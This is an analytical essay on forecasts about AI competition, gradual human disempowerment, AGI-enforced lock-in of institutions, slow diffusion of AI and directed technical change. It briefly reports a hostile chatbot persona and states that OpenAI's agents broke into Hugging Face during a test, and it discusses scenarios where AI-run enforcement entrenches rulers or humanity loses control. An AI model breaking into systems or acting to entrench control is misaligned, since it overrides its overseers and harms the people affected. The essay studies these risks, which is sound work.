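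The main objection to AI Now's argument is that a claim can be both useful to a company and true. Google's hurried launch of Bard and the billions spent on chips show that American companies are racing one another. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, and Altman responded by promising to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. A narrower version of AI Now's argument still holds. Strong competition from China would not by itself justify an exemption from state law, and a company that asks for one on those grounds still has to show that the law would slow it down.

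Critics say that AI developers' calls to slow down serve the developers' own interests. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was frightening people into accepting rules that would protect it from competitors. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part about whether federal law should override state law. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down would also suit the developers financially, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors want profits.

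The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation of regulatory capture. In his view, real capture takes years and happens mostly out of sight, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry. According to UA.News, which reports both sides of the dispute, Amodei would apply the new rules only to developers at or near the state of the art but does not say exactly where the line should fall. Its placement matters a great deal because rules that also covered small companies would be more likely to protect the leaders.

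Developers could profit from either a race or a slowdown, so their financial interest does not show which of their claims are sincere. Decisions that cost them money are better evidence. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore stronger evidence of its sincerity than its essays are, and its withdrawn February promise is evidence against it.

Talk of a race may also make the race more dangerous. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in 2018 that the language of an arms race could create risks even if nobody was yet racing, because it encourages countries to see one another as enemies. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei on similar grounds. In the racing model, this hostility would appear as higher enmity. If the lead stayed at 0.3, raising enmity from 0.6 to 0.9 would lower the leader's safety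 level from 0.5 to 0.33.

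## Forecasts that competition will decide how advanced AI develops

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe made a more general version of the argument that American developers cannot slow down unless Chinese ones do. He was defending a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. Scholars mostly used the term as a criticism, but Dafoe thought the idea was partly right and that competition explained why.

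### What competition selects

Dafoe's argument is about which competitors will last, whereas the racing model is about how careless they will be. He argues that a country or company can refuse a useful technology, but if the technology makes its users richer or better armed, those who refuse it lose ground. Some then adopt it, and the others lose influence. The technology can spread everywhere even if most people would have preferred a world without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blunter version from a 2024 article that Dafoe co-wrote, which says that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

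How well the argument works depends mainly on the scale at which it is applied. If a technology raises annual growth from 1 to 3 per cent, a country that adopts it will have an economy only about 10 per cent larger after five years than that of an equal country that refused it, but 2.7 times as large after fifty. Historians will therefore tend to find choice and accident when they follow a few inventors for a decade, and necessity when they compare continents over centuries. Dafoe thinks both findings can be right.

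Competition rules out options that lose badly, but it is a poor guide to which of several workable designs will win. By 1900, for example, competition between states had made railways close to compulsory in Europe. A European power without them would have been in serious trouble, because its army would have had to march while the enemy's travelled by train. But this competition did not determine the track gauge. George Stephenson's gauge spread because others copied it, and Russia and Spain managed with gauges of their own.

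Refusing a technology can also succeed for a long time. Japanese armies used firearms heavily in the late sixteenth century, but the Tokugawa shoguns, who later ruled a unified country, restricted gunmaking and cut off most foreign contact. They had no strong rival at home and no neighbour about to invade, so for two centuries they had little reason to improve their weapons. Historians disagree about whether Japan gave up guns or merely stopped developing them. American steam warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate fell within 15 years.

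Two modern decisions to give up a technology have lasted even though the countries involved were not isolated from competitors. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and an international ban followed in the 1970s. The Soviet Union secretly kept a huge programme going but gained no obvious advantage from it, because biological weapons are hard to aim and both sides had nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, changed the incentives by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Joining became the better commercial choice, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell.

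At the end of 2026, AI developers have strong rivals, many buyers expect AI to save them money, and no treaty makes it profitable to abstain from AI. Dafoe's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that most countries and large firms will use AI, but a weaker reason to expect any particular kind of AI or way of using it.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues, most of them AI researchers, argue that competition could cause humanity to lose its influence without any AI system trying to seize power. They say economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because all three need people's work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

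Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Companies need workers, who spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and so does workers' influence over what companies make. A manager who dislikes replacing workers with AI may have little choice. A company that waits for human approval will be slower than one that doesn't, a trained AI system can be copied, unlike an experienced employee, and employing people brings taxes and safety rules that so far hardly apply to AI. Workers who expect a machine to take over their occupation also stop training for it, which makes employers more dependent on the machine.

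The change might be pleasant at first. In an invented example, an economy produces 100 and households buy 70 of it. AI then raises output to 1,000, and households, living on dividends and benefits, buy 140. They are twice as rich, but their share of demand has fallen from 70 to 14 per cent, so companies have much less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities. If AI companies' demand triples the price of land and energy, the households' 140 buys a third less land and energy than their 70 did. Wages may also be a poor warning sign. In a scenario the paper adapts from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for some years and then collapse before the last tasks are automated.

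The argument about culture is similar. Until recently, ideas needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and increasingly read content, so an idea that spreads well among them might survive even if it harms people. The paper's example is the hostile Bing chatbot of 2023, which called itself Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data, and a short prompt could later make another company's model behave the same way. This is the weakest part of the case, because Sydney did little harm and developers now usually train their products not to imitate it.

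States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harsh governments therefore had reasons to build schools and to avoid provoking the families their soldiers came from. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have fewer such reasons. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil states, which can live on oil revenue and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

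The oil comparison is useful, but the evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and did not find that growing dependence on oil made them less democratic. Oil may do more to keep an autocracy in power than to turn a democracy into one. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so it is not an example of the complete independence from people that the paper describes.

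Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can't be relied on to correct one another, because a loss of influence in one makes it harder to defend the others. For instance, having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income would move the problem, since citizens would then depend on the state for their living when it no longer depended on them. If the state instead regulated AI-made culture, it would gain power over what voters believe. Giving voters more direct power would make the government more exposed to whatever was shaping their opinions. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

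Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be irreversible and might end in human extinction, because keeping people alive takes land and energy that would have other uses. They give no probability of their own, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate in 2024 was a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand over control in a way that led to its extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040.

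### Owners, voters and AI assistants

One objection is that people will still own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that the English landed aristocracy held most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began, yet lost power to factory owners. But the factory owners were people too, and many aristocrats stayed rich. Today a pension fund can also own a small part of every listed company, so it doesn't have to guess which industry will grow. The example is better evidence that established owners can lose power to new ones than that owners in general can lose power to the machines they own.

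The paper's better reply is that if AI managers make thousands of decisions an hour for reasons no shareholder can follow, shareholders may collect dividends without being able to direct the company. How serious this is depends on whether shareholders could still dismiss the managers, and whether a rival AI system could give them an honest account of what the managers were doing.

Even if owners keep control, most people own very little. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho warns that control could end up with a small elite that owns the AI and no longer needs anyone else's labour. He thinks advanced economies built their welfare states partly to head off revolution. An elite with robot workers and soldiers would have less to fear, and so less reason to pay for schools or a basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic,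 and wants competition policy to stop a few AI companies from absorbing much of the economy. His remedy is in tension with Kulveit and colleagues' diagnosis, because breaking up a dominant company creates more rivals, each under more pressure to replace its staff.

Voters could outlaw some uses of AI or tax it heavily. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but expect them to matter less as politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. They also expect a government with automated police to find it easier to ignore an angry public. The argument about politicians relying on AI seems the weaker of the two, because ministers already depend on officials and lawyers for work they could not do themselves, and elections still change what governments do. Automated police would remove a check on government that has no obvious replacement.

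A final hope is that every person will have a loyal AI assistant that warns them of what is happening and argues on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such "AI delegates", but they don't think that making each system obey its user is enough. A company's loyal AI will advise it to replace its staff if that is good for the company, even if everyone is worse off when all companies do the same. The ten industries in the theory of general-purpose technologies had a similar problem, since each acted sensibly and all ended up worse off. Assistants could help people negotiate an agreement, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

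Legal limits on AI have the same weakness. The more profit a rule makes companies give up, the more they will try to get round it, and a country that gives up growth to keep people in charge may fall behind one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call such limits stopgaps unless countries adopt them together. The forecast needs Dafoe's argument again here, because if a country could keep people involved without giving up much, its citizens would have no reason to accept losing their influence.

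### A public that fights back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, on the sociological grounds that people rarely accept such changes without resistance. Jedlička argues that nearly all the feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse, and that they leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, riots, new parties and new laws. They therefore depict a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, on this account.

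His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that the direct effect of both was often short-lived. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry kept mechanising. The Swing Riots support his case better, because many farmers did without threshing machines for years afterwards, which led the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé to judge them the most effective machine-breaking of the century. Even so, farmers eventually adopted the machines.

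Jedlička thinks opponents of AI may be better organised, since many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules protecting their work from AI. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend the industry their jobs depend on. Both camps could grow as some people bond with AI companions and want them protected, while others resent being watched and guided by machines.

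He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong employment protection and welfare systems, the Chinese Communist Party can restrict a technology it finds threatening, and the United States leaves more to companies. He argues from path dependence, citing Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 as a single political decision that settled an industrial conflict. The Act is a weak example because it mostly confirmed a lead that Stephenson's gauge already had.

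His most original idea is the "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, before the AI exists. A forecast of disaster could prevent the disaster by alarming people into action. It could also help bring it about, if a government suppressed the resulting protests and entrenched the AI companies.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict, but he overstates how passive people are in their forecast. They do discuss protest, and argue that automated policing would make it less effective. Automated policing does not yet work reliably, and the Luddites faced human soldiers, so their case can't be used to check this claim. The two sides also agree more than it first appears about where AI development could lead. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, and that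 a long quiet decline could come before conflict erupts. His criticism suggests that the path they describe is less likely to be smooth. To show that the outcome would be different, he would also need to answer Dafoe by explaining why a country that restrained AI after a revolt would not lose ground to one that hadn't. Anyone who argues that institutions can steer AI towards more useful forms would also need to answer Dafoe.

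Measurements would make the dispute easier to settle. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of large companies' major decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. If people's share of income fell sharply in several democracies but their governments still responded to voters as before, that would cast serious doubt on the central claim about dependence.

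### Lock-in by enforcement

Other forecasts concern people who get hold of advanced AI and deliberately use it to keep things as they are, whereas nobody in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario intends the outcome. The main source is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. The paper argues that institutions run by such systems could pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, perhaps much longer.

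Their argument starts from the fact that a computer can copy a file exactly and repair damaged copies, whereas human successors never inherit their predecessors' values exactly. Suppose a stored digit has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted between inspections. If the computer keeps three copies and goes with the majority, an error survives only if at least two copies are corrupted between the same inspections, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance of a surviving error is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. This works only if the copies fail independently, and a saboteur or a mistake in the original design could corrupt them all at once.

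The philosopher William MacAskill uses their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He imagines a government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution and builds every police and military robot to obey that AGI in disputes. The government stores copies of the AGI in several places and, as the working systems learn and change, reloads the original to check that they have not drifted. MacAskill compares this with calling up James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

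He adds other ways rulers could avoid being replaced. They might live indefinitely, as people or as digital copies. He asks what would have happened if Stalin could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design later generations to agree with them, which would make even a secret police unnecessary. Two countries could bind each other to a treaty by building their robots to enforce it, if each could inspect the other's systems.

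This mechanism differs from the lock-in of keyboards and railway gauges, which rested on the cost of switching. Under MacAskill's constitution, the robots would prevent a switch even if it cost nothing and benefited everyone. A converter, a subsidy or an agreed date for changing over can end the older kind of lock-in, but none of these helps against an enforcer that treats any agreement to switch as a crime.

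The argument also assumes that engineers can give an AGI a complicated goal and be sure that it has that goal. They cannot do this reliably now. If they fail, the AGI might enforce something nobody chose, and that could last just as long. Even a perfectly preserved constitution may be unclear when circumstances change. The original AGI could interpret it for a technology its writers never imagined, but that interpretation would be a new decision. A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, a LessWrong summary of the essay, objected that beings who can redesign themselves and their successors sound like a source of instability. That seems right unless somebody already controls which designs are allowed.

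### From decades to millions of years

The lock-ins historians can study have lasted for decades, or in a few cases a century or two. Public railways have used Stephenson's gauge for nearly 200 years, and keyboards have used QWERTY for about 150. Lock-ins that a government enforced lasted no longer. America's strict controls on satellite exports lasted about 15 years, and the Data Encryption Standard's short key about 24.

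To last a million years, an institution must have an extremely low chance of failing in any given century. In the table, that chance is assumed to be the same in every century.

| Chance of failing in a century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | Practically none |
| 1% | 90% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 37% |

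MacAskill's best historical example is the US Constitution, which has preserved some of its framers' liberal values, in modified form, for about 250 years. An institution in the first row of the table would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the Constitution's survival is no evidence that anything belongs in the last row.

MacAskill grants that the past has been in constant flux, but replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. Rulers have died, misjudged their successors and faced inventions they had not foreseen, and he thinks advanced technology could remove each of these causes of change. He also argues that a regime could use ten safe years to arrange twenty more, and those twenty to arrange forty, so it need not be secure for a million years at the outset. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

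The arithmetic partly supports him. If each period is twice as long as the last and carries the same 10 per cent risk of failure, 17 periods cover 1.3 million years, and the regime has a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all. If the risk also halves each time, its chance of lasting for ever is about 81 per cent. But both cases require the regime to become safer at least as fast as its plans grow longer, and no government has managed that for more than a few periods.

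His own examples of enforcement had mixed results. The Albigensian Crusade, which began in 1209, killed about 200,000 Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. But three centuries after the crusade, southern France had many Protestants. In England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. Enforcers have sometimes destroyed an alternative permanently, but have found it much harder to prevent new ones. An AI-run state might be better at both, though we cannot estimate how much better from the historical record.

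Past lock-ins provide little evidence for or against claims that a lock-in could last millions of years, since the proposed mechanism has never existed. The case for these claims rests on forecasts about technology. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-run future will be. In the LessWrong summary, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, starts within ten years at over one in three. Someone who thinks such an explosion is unlikely, or that AGI will remain hard to control, has no historical reason to share his conclusion.

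Competition would also be an obstacle to MacAskill's permanent constitution. A regime that froze its institutions would sometimes have to refuse a useful technology, and on Dafoe's argument it would then lose ground to a rival that accepted it. The constitution could therefore last only if competition had ended or become harmless. MacAskill says this could happen if one country or alliance won so decisively that no rival remained, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody else. Defence has had the advantage before, for example with castles, but attackers eventually overcame it each time. He thinks distances between stars might make it permanent.

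## Forecasts that adoption is slow and the direction of AI can be chosen

Most forecasts in which competition takes control away from people assume that AI will soon do most kinds of work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect that to take decades. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue separately that societies can influence whether AI mainly replaces workers or assists them. Either claim could be true without the other, since AI could spread slowly and mainly replace workers, or spread quickly and mainly assist them.

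### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect its effects to be large. They distinguish methods, such as large language models, from applications, the products people can use, and from adoption, the decision to use a product. Adoption takes decades to spread through an economy, so a sudden improvement in methods need not cause sudden economic change.

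Applications lag behind methods because they have to work outside the laboratory. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades because the cars' mistakes could kill people.

Testing can also mislead. The medical software company Epic built a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The model looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical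 methods.

Adoption figures can exaggerate how much people use a technology. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it made those hours a quarter more productive, labour productivity would rise by less than 1 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, so they need an answer to Dafoe's argument about competition. They point out that steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners once competed by neglecting safety, and that regulation ended this by making companies pay for the harm. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo leads, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. This is a good answer for companies that share a regulator, but it does not address rivalry between states, and the essay explicitly leaves out military AI.

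### Ding's theory of national power

Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the study of electricity in the armed forces with Dafoe, applies a similar argument to countries. In an interview with Stanford HAI, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), he argues that how powerful a country becomes depends more on how widely it applies a general-purpose technology than on whether it leads a few new industries, which is the usual explanation.

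His first example is a British process of the late 1700s that made wrought iron cheap. Iron goods were never a large share of British exports, and the main economic benefit began only in about 1815, as factories adopted iron machinery. His second example is American manufacturing between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were ahead in science and made sophisticated machine tools, but American firms used such tools in many more industries to make interchangeable parts.

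Ding attributes this to the supply of ordinary engineers. Britain trained too few, while Germany trained many but taught them theory and gave them weak links to industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act funded universities with a mission to teach the "mechanical arts", and within a few decades the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred.

The American case fits the theory, but the United States also had a huge domestic market and expensive labour, which gave manufacturers other reasons to buy machines. Industrial growth may have created demand for engineers as much as it resulted from their work. These causes are hard to separate because there have been so few industrial revolutions to compare.

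Ding thinks AI might not affect national productivity growth until the 2050s, four decades after the deep learning advances of the 2010s. He recommends training many more people to apply AI and giving small firms vouchers to buy help from universities or leading companies. In *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, Ding (2022) adds that the developer of a general algorithm lacks the data needed to adapt it to each industry. AI needs information to flow between developers and users, so secrecy and a few national champions suit it less well than they may suit aircraft. He finds that China partly understood this. Its 2021 five-year plan backed open-source software for the first time, even though a Chinese white paper had reported that 66 per cent of the world's open-source AI developers were in the United States.

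### What the figures for 2026 show

AI has reached businesses quickly. In 2018 a US Census Bureau survey found that only 3 per cent of American firms had adopted it. On a later Census question, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). Electric motors took decades to spread through American factories, but the two rates are hard to compare because historians measure the share of power the motors supplied, while the Census counts any firm that uses AI, even for a single task.

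The reported benefits of AI have grown less than its adoption. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

User numbers raise the same problem. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. They also dismissed ChatGPT's first 100 million users as curious early adopters, noting that it took about another year to reach 200 million. That slowdown did not last, and by October 2025 OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users.

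Software development is the best test, because programmers adopted AI early and face few legal barriers. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026) describes a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more software releases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has greatly sped up the building, which was never most of the job. MIT Sloan's account of research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang also gives a 30 per cent rise in releases, without a matching rise in downloads.

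They treat this as evidence of slow diffusion, and the missing downloads support that interpretation. But 30 per cent more releases within a few years would be a large gain for most industries, and factory owners waited much longer for comparable benefits from electricity.

The evidence on jobs is also more mixed than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. New York asks companies announcing mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 2 per cent had made large staff cuts because of AI they had already introduced, while 21 per cent had made them in anticipation of AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that AI has slowed the growth of employment among American software engineers by about 3 percentage points a year. Over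 three years, that would leave roughly 8 per cent fewer of these jobs than there would have been without AI. The estimate excludes people who became self-employed, but layoff notices do not show jobs lost because companies hired fewer people.

Unreliability explains part of the gap between what models can do and what firms use them for. An agent that scores 70 per cent on a test may succeed every time on 70 per cent of the tasks, or fail unpredictably on any of them. A firm can hand over those tasks in the first case but can't safely hand over any in the second. Narayanan reports in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that models' reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose dramatically.

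The fastest change is inside the AI companies. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. It also says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, as rated by its own models. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks lasting a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

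The figures for company earnings, software releases and layoffs therefore favour slow diffusion. Business adoption, user numbers, the laboratories' reports and the slower growth in software jobs count against it. Economy-wide productivity is weak evidence either way so far, since Baily and colleagues still described AI's effect on it as uncertain in 2026.

### Does AI research break the comparison with electricity?

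Unlike electricity, which could not design a better generator, AI is already helping to design better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that even an AI that improved its own design would not remove many of the limits on AI's effects, because those limits lie outside the technology. A model might invent a drug in a day, for example, but clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. They conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan had made this condition part of the main claim, saying that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

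He also doubts that current systems are close to replacing researchers, because AI does best at tasks whose results a computer can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the work. The agents did all the engineering, but those authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since.

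A bigger difficulty is that AI might speed up its own adoption. Narayanan expects the slowest stage to be adaptation, in which firms reorganise around the technology. Much of that is office work, such as connecting old databases, writing down procedures and retraining staff. An AI system might plan some of this reorganisation, whereas an electric motor couldn't plan a new factory. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start. If so, the forty years that electrification took are a poor guide to how long adaptation to AI will take. But software releases are still growing far more slowly than code, which suggests that AI has not yet removed this bottleneck even for programmers.

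*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, makes the related objection that early gradual effects do not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor have made their position harder to test by calling their claim "almost tautological" and saying that new breakthroughs should not make people doubt it. Their prediction that transformation will take decades can be proved wrong, but confirming it would take decades.

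They did make two predictions that researchers can check sooner. They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This gives serious reason to doubt the second prediction but doesn't refute it, since people often give to charity willingly.

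They also argue that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and that this gives society time to respond. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was using them.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

Acemoglu and Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that better technology doesn't automatically raise wages. Employers hire more people, and compete for them by paying more, when an extra worker adds a lot to output. Suppose a warehouse with 100 workers ships 10,000 parcels a day. Robots that let ten workers ship 12,000 raise the average per worker from 100 to 1,200, but an eleventh worker may add nothing. Scanners that let each of the 100 workers ship 120 parcels also bring the total to 12,000, and they make each additional worker worth more to the employer.

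Their main historical example is Britain's industrial revolution, when workers' pay rose little for decades while output grew. Wages improved later in the nineteenth century, as railways and new industries created different kinds of work and workers gained political power. Other economic historians give more weight to war, population growth and food prices in explaining the early stagnation.

Replacing workers can be more profitable than making them more productive, even when it raises output only slightly. A program that replaces an employee who costs $60,000 can sell for nearly that much, while one that makes the same employee 10 per cent more productive is worth about $6,000. Managers may also automate to weaken a union or avoid sharing profits with staff. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for machines that displace workers without raising productivity much,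 such as self-service checkouts.

### Directed technical change

The theory behind this argument is directed technical change, which Acemoglu helped to develop. It holds that researchers work on whatever kind of technology promises more profit, and that this depends on three things:

- **Relative prices.** Expensive labour makes inventions that save labour more valuable.
- **Market size.** An invention earns more if more people can use it. Acemoglu suggested that the growing number of American graduates encouraged companies to develop computers and software for graduates to use.
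- **Past research.** New inventions are easier in a field that already has many, as the study of car patents found.

Prices and market size can push innovation in opposite directions, because a shortage of workers makes replacing them more valuable but also shrinks the market for tools they would use. A temporary policy can have a lasting result because past research influences later research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that research on replacing workers has built up a stock of 120 and research on assisting them a stock of 100. Profit is proportional to the stock, researchers choose the more profitable field, and each year of research adds 10. Without a policy, everyone works on replacement. A 25 per cent subsidy for assistance changes this:

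| Year | Profit from replacing | Stock of assisting research | Profit from assisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with subsidy | 120 | 100 | 125 |
| 2, with subsidy | 120 | 110 | 137.5 |
| 3, with subsidy | 120 | 120 | 150 |
| 4, no subsidy | 120 | 130 | 130 |

After three years the government can stop paying, because assistance is now the more profitable field without a subsidy. If the government had waited ten years to begin, the stocks would have been 220 and 100, and it would have needed an initial subsidy of more than 120 per cent and 13 years of support. Acemoglu, Aghion and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion about clean energy in 2012. Their result holds only if clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes, and the same condition would apply to the two kinds of AI.

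### Remedies, and the problem of choosing

Acemoglu and Johnson propose taxing labour and machines more equally. Acemoglu and two co-authors estimated in 2020 that American taxes took at least a quarter of labour income but only about 5 per cent of the income from equipment and software. If a worker costs 100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs 110, taxes of 25 and 5 per cent raise those costs to 125 and 115.50, so the company buys the machine even though it uses more resources.

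They also want governments to break up the largest technology companies, give workers more say over new technology, and subsidise research on tools that help workers. A tax on digital advertising would make it less profitable to build services around collecting data and holding people's attention.

The main objection is that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will assist workers. Narayanan notes that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. A government that discouraged cash machines in 1975 to protect tellers would have worked against its own goal. However, the number of American tellers has since fallen as customers moved to online banking.

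It is also hard to tell whether current AI tools help workers or replace them. A coding agent replaces much of the typing but may increase the demand for engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that translators had suffered substantial job losses, but Narayanan said in 2026 that translators' employment had stayed more or less stable. Acemoglu and Johnson point to renewable energy as evidence that governments can redirect innovation. But regulators can measure the carbon dioxide from a power station, and they have no comparable way to measure whether a program helps workers or replaces them.

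This objection is strong against subsidies for particular kinds of AI but much weaker against equalising taxes, because equalising them does not require officials to predict anything. Ding gives a related warning that a government may have the power to set a standard early on but know too little about the technology to choose well. He calls such a government a "blind giant", a phrase he borrows from Paul David.

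Acemoglu and Johnson also have a partial answer to Dafoe. A country that avoids so-so automation gives up little output, so it should not fall far behind its rivals. It would lose much more by discouraging AI that both replaced workers and greatly raised productivity, so Dafoe's argument still applies to that kind of AI.

### Frey's case for decentralisation

If nobody knows the best direction, one response is to let many people try different ones. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues that central coordination works well for copying and refining known technologies, but that new ones need independent experiments. The Soviet Union had talented scientists and built its own version of Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, but officials directed its research and it fell behind in computing.

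Coordination in Japan succeeded at first. Japanese firms worked closely with their suppliers, and by 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones. About two-thirds of Japanese industrial research went into improving production processes. This focus helped less once software and the internet became more important than hardware. In the United States, antitrust pressure had led IBM to sell software separately from its machines, and the government had broken up AT&T, so new companies had room to enter.

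Frey fears that China and the United States, the two leading AI countries, are becoming more centralised. China favours politically reliable companies, and American start-ups face dominant suppliers and contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. By his 2025 figures, Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI controlled about 70 per cent of the commercial language-model market, and Nvidia had about 92 per cent of the market for specialised training chips. Anthropic's growth and the spread of Google's and Amazon's chips have since weakened that evidence.

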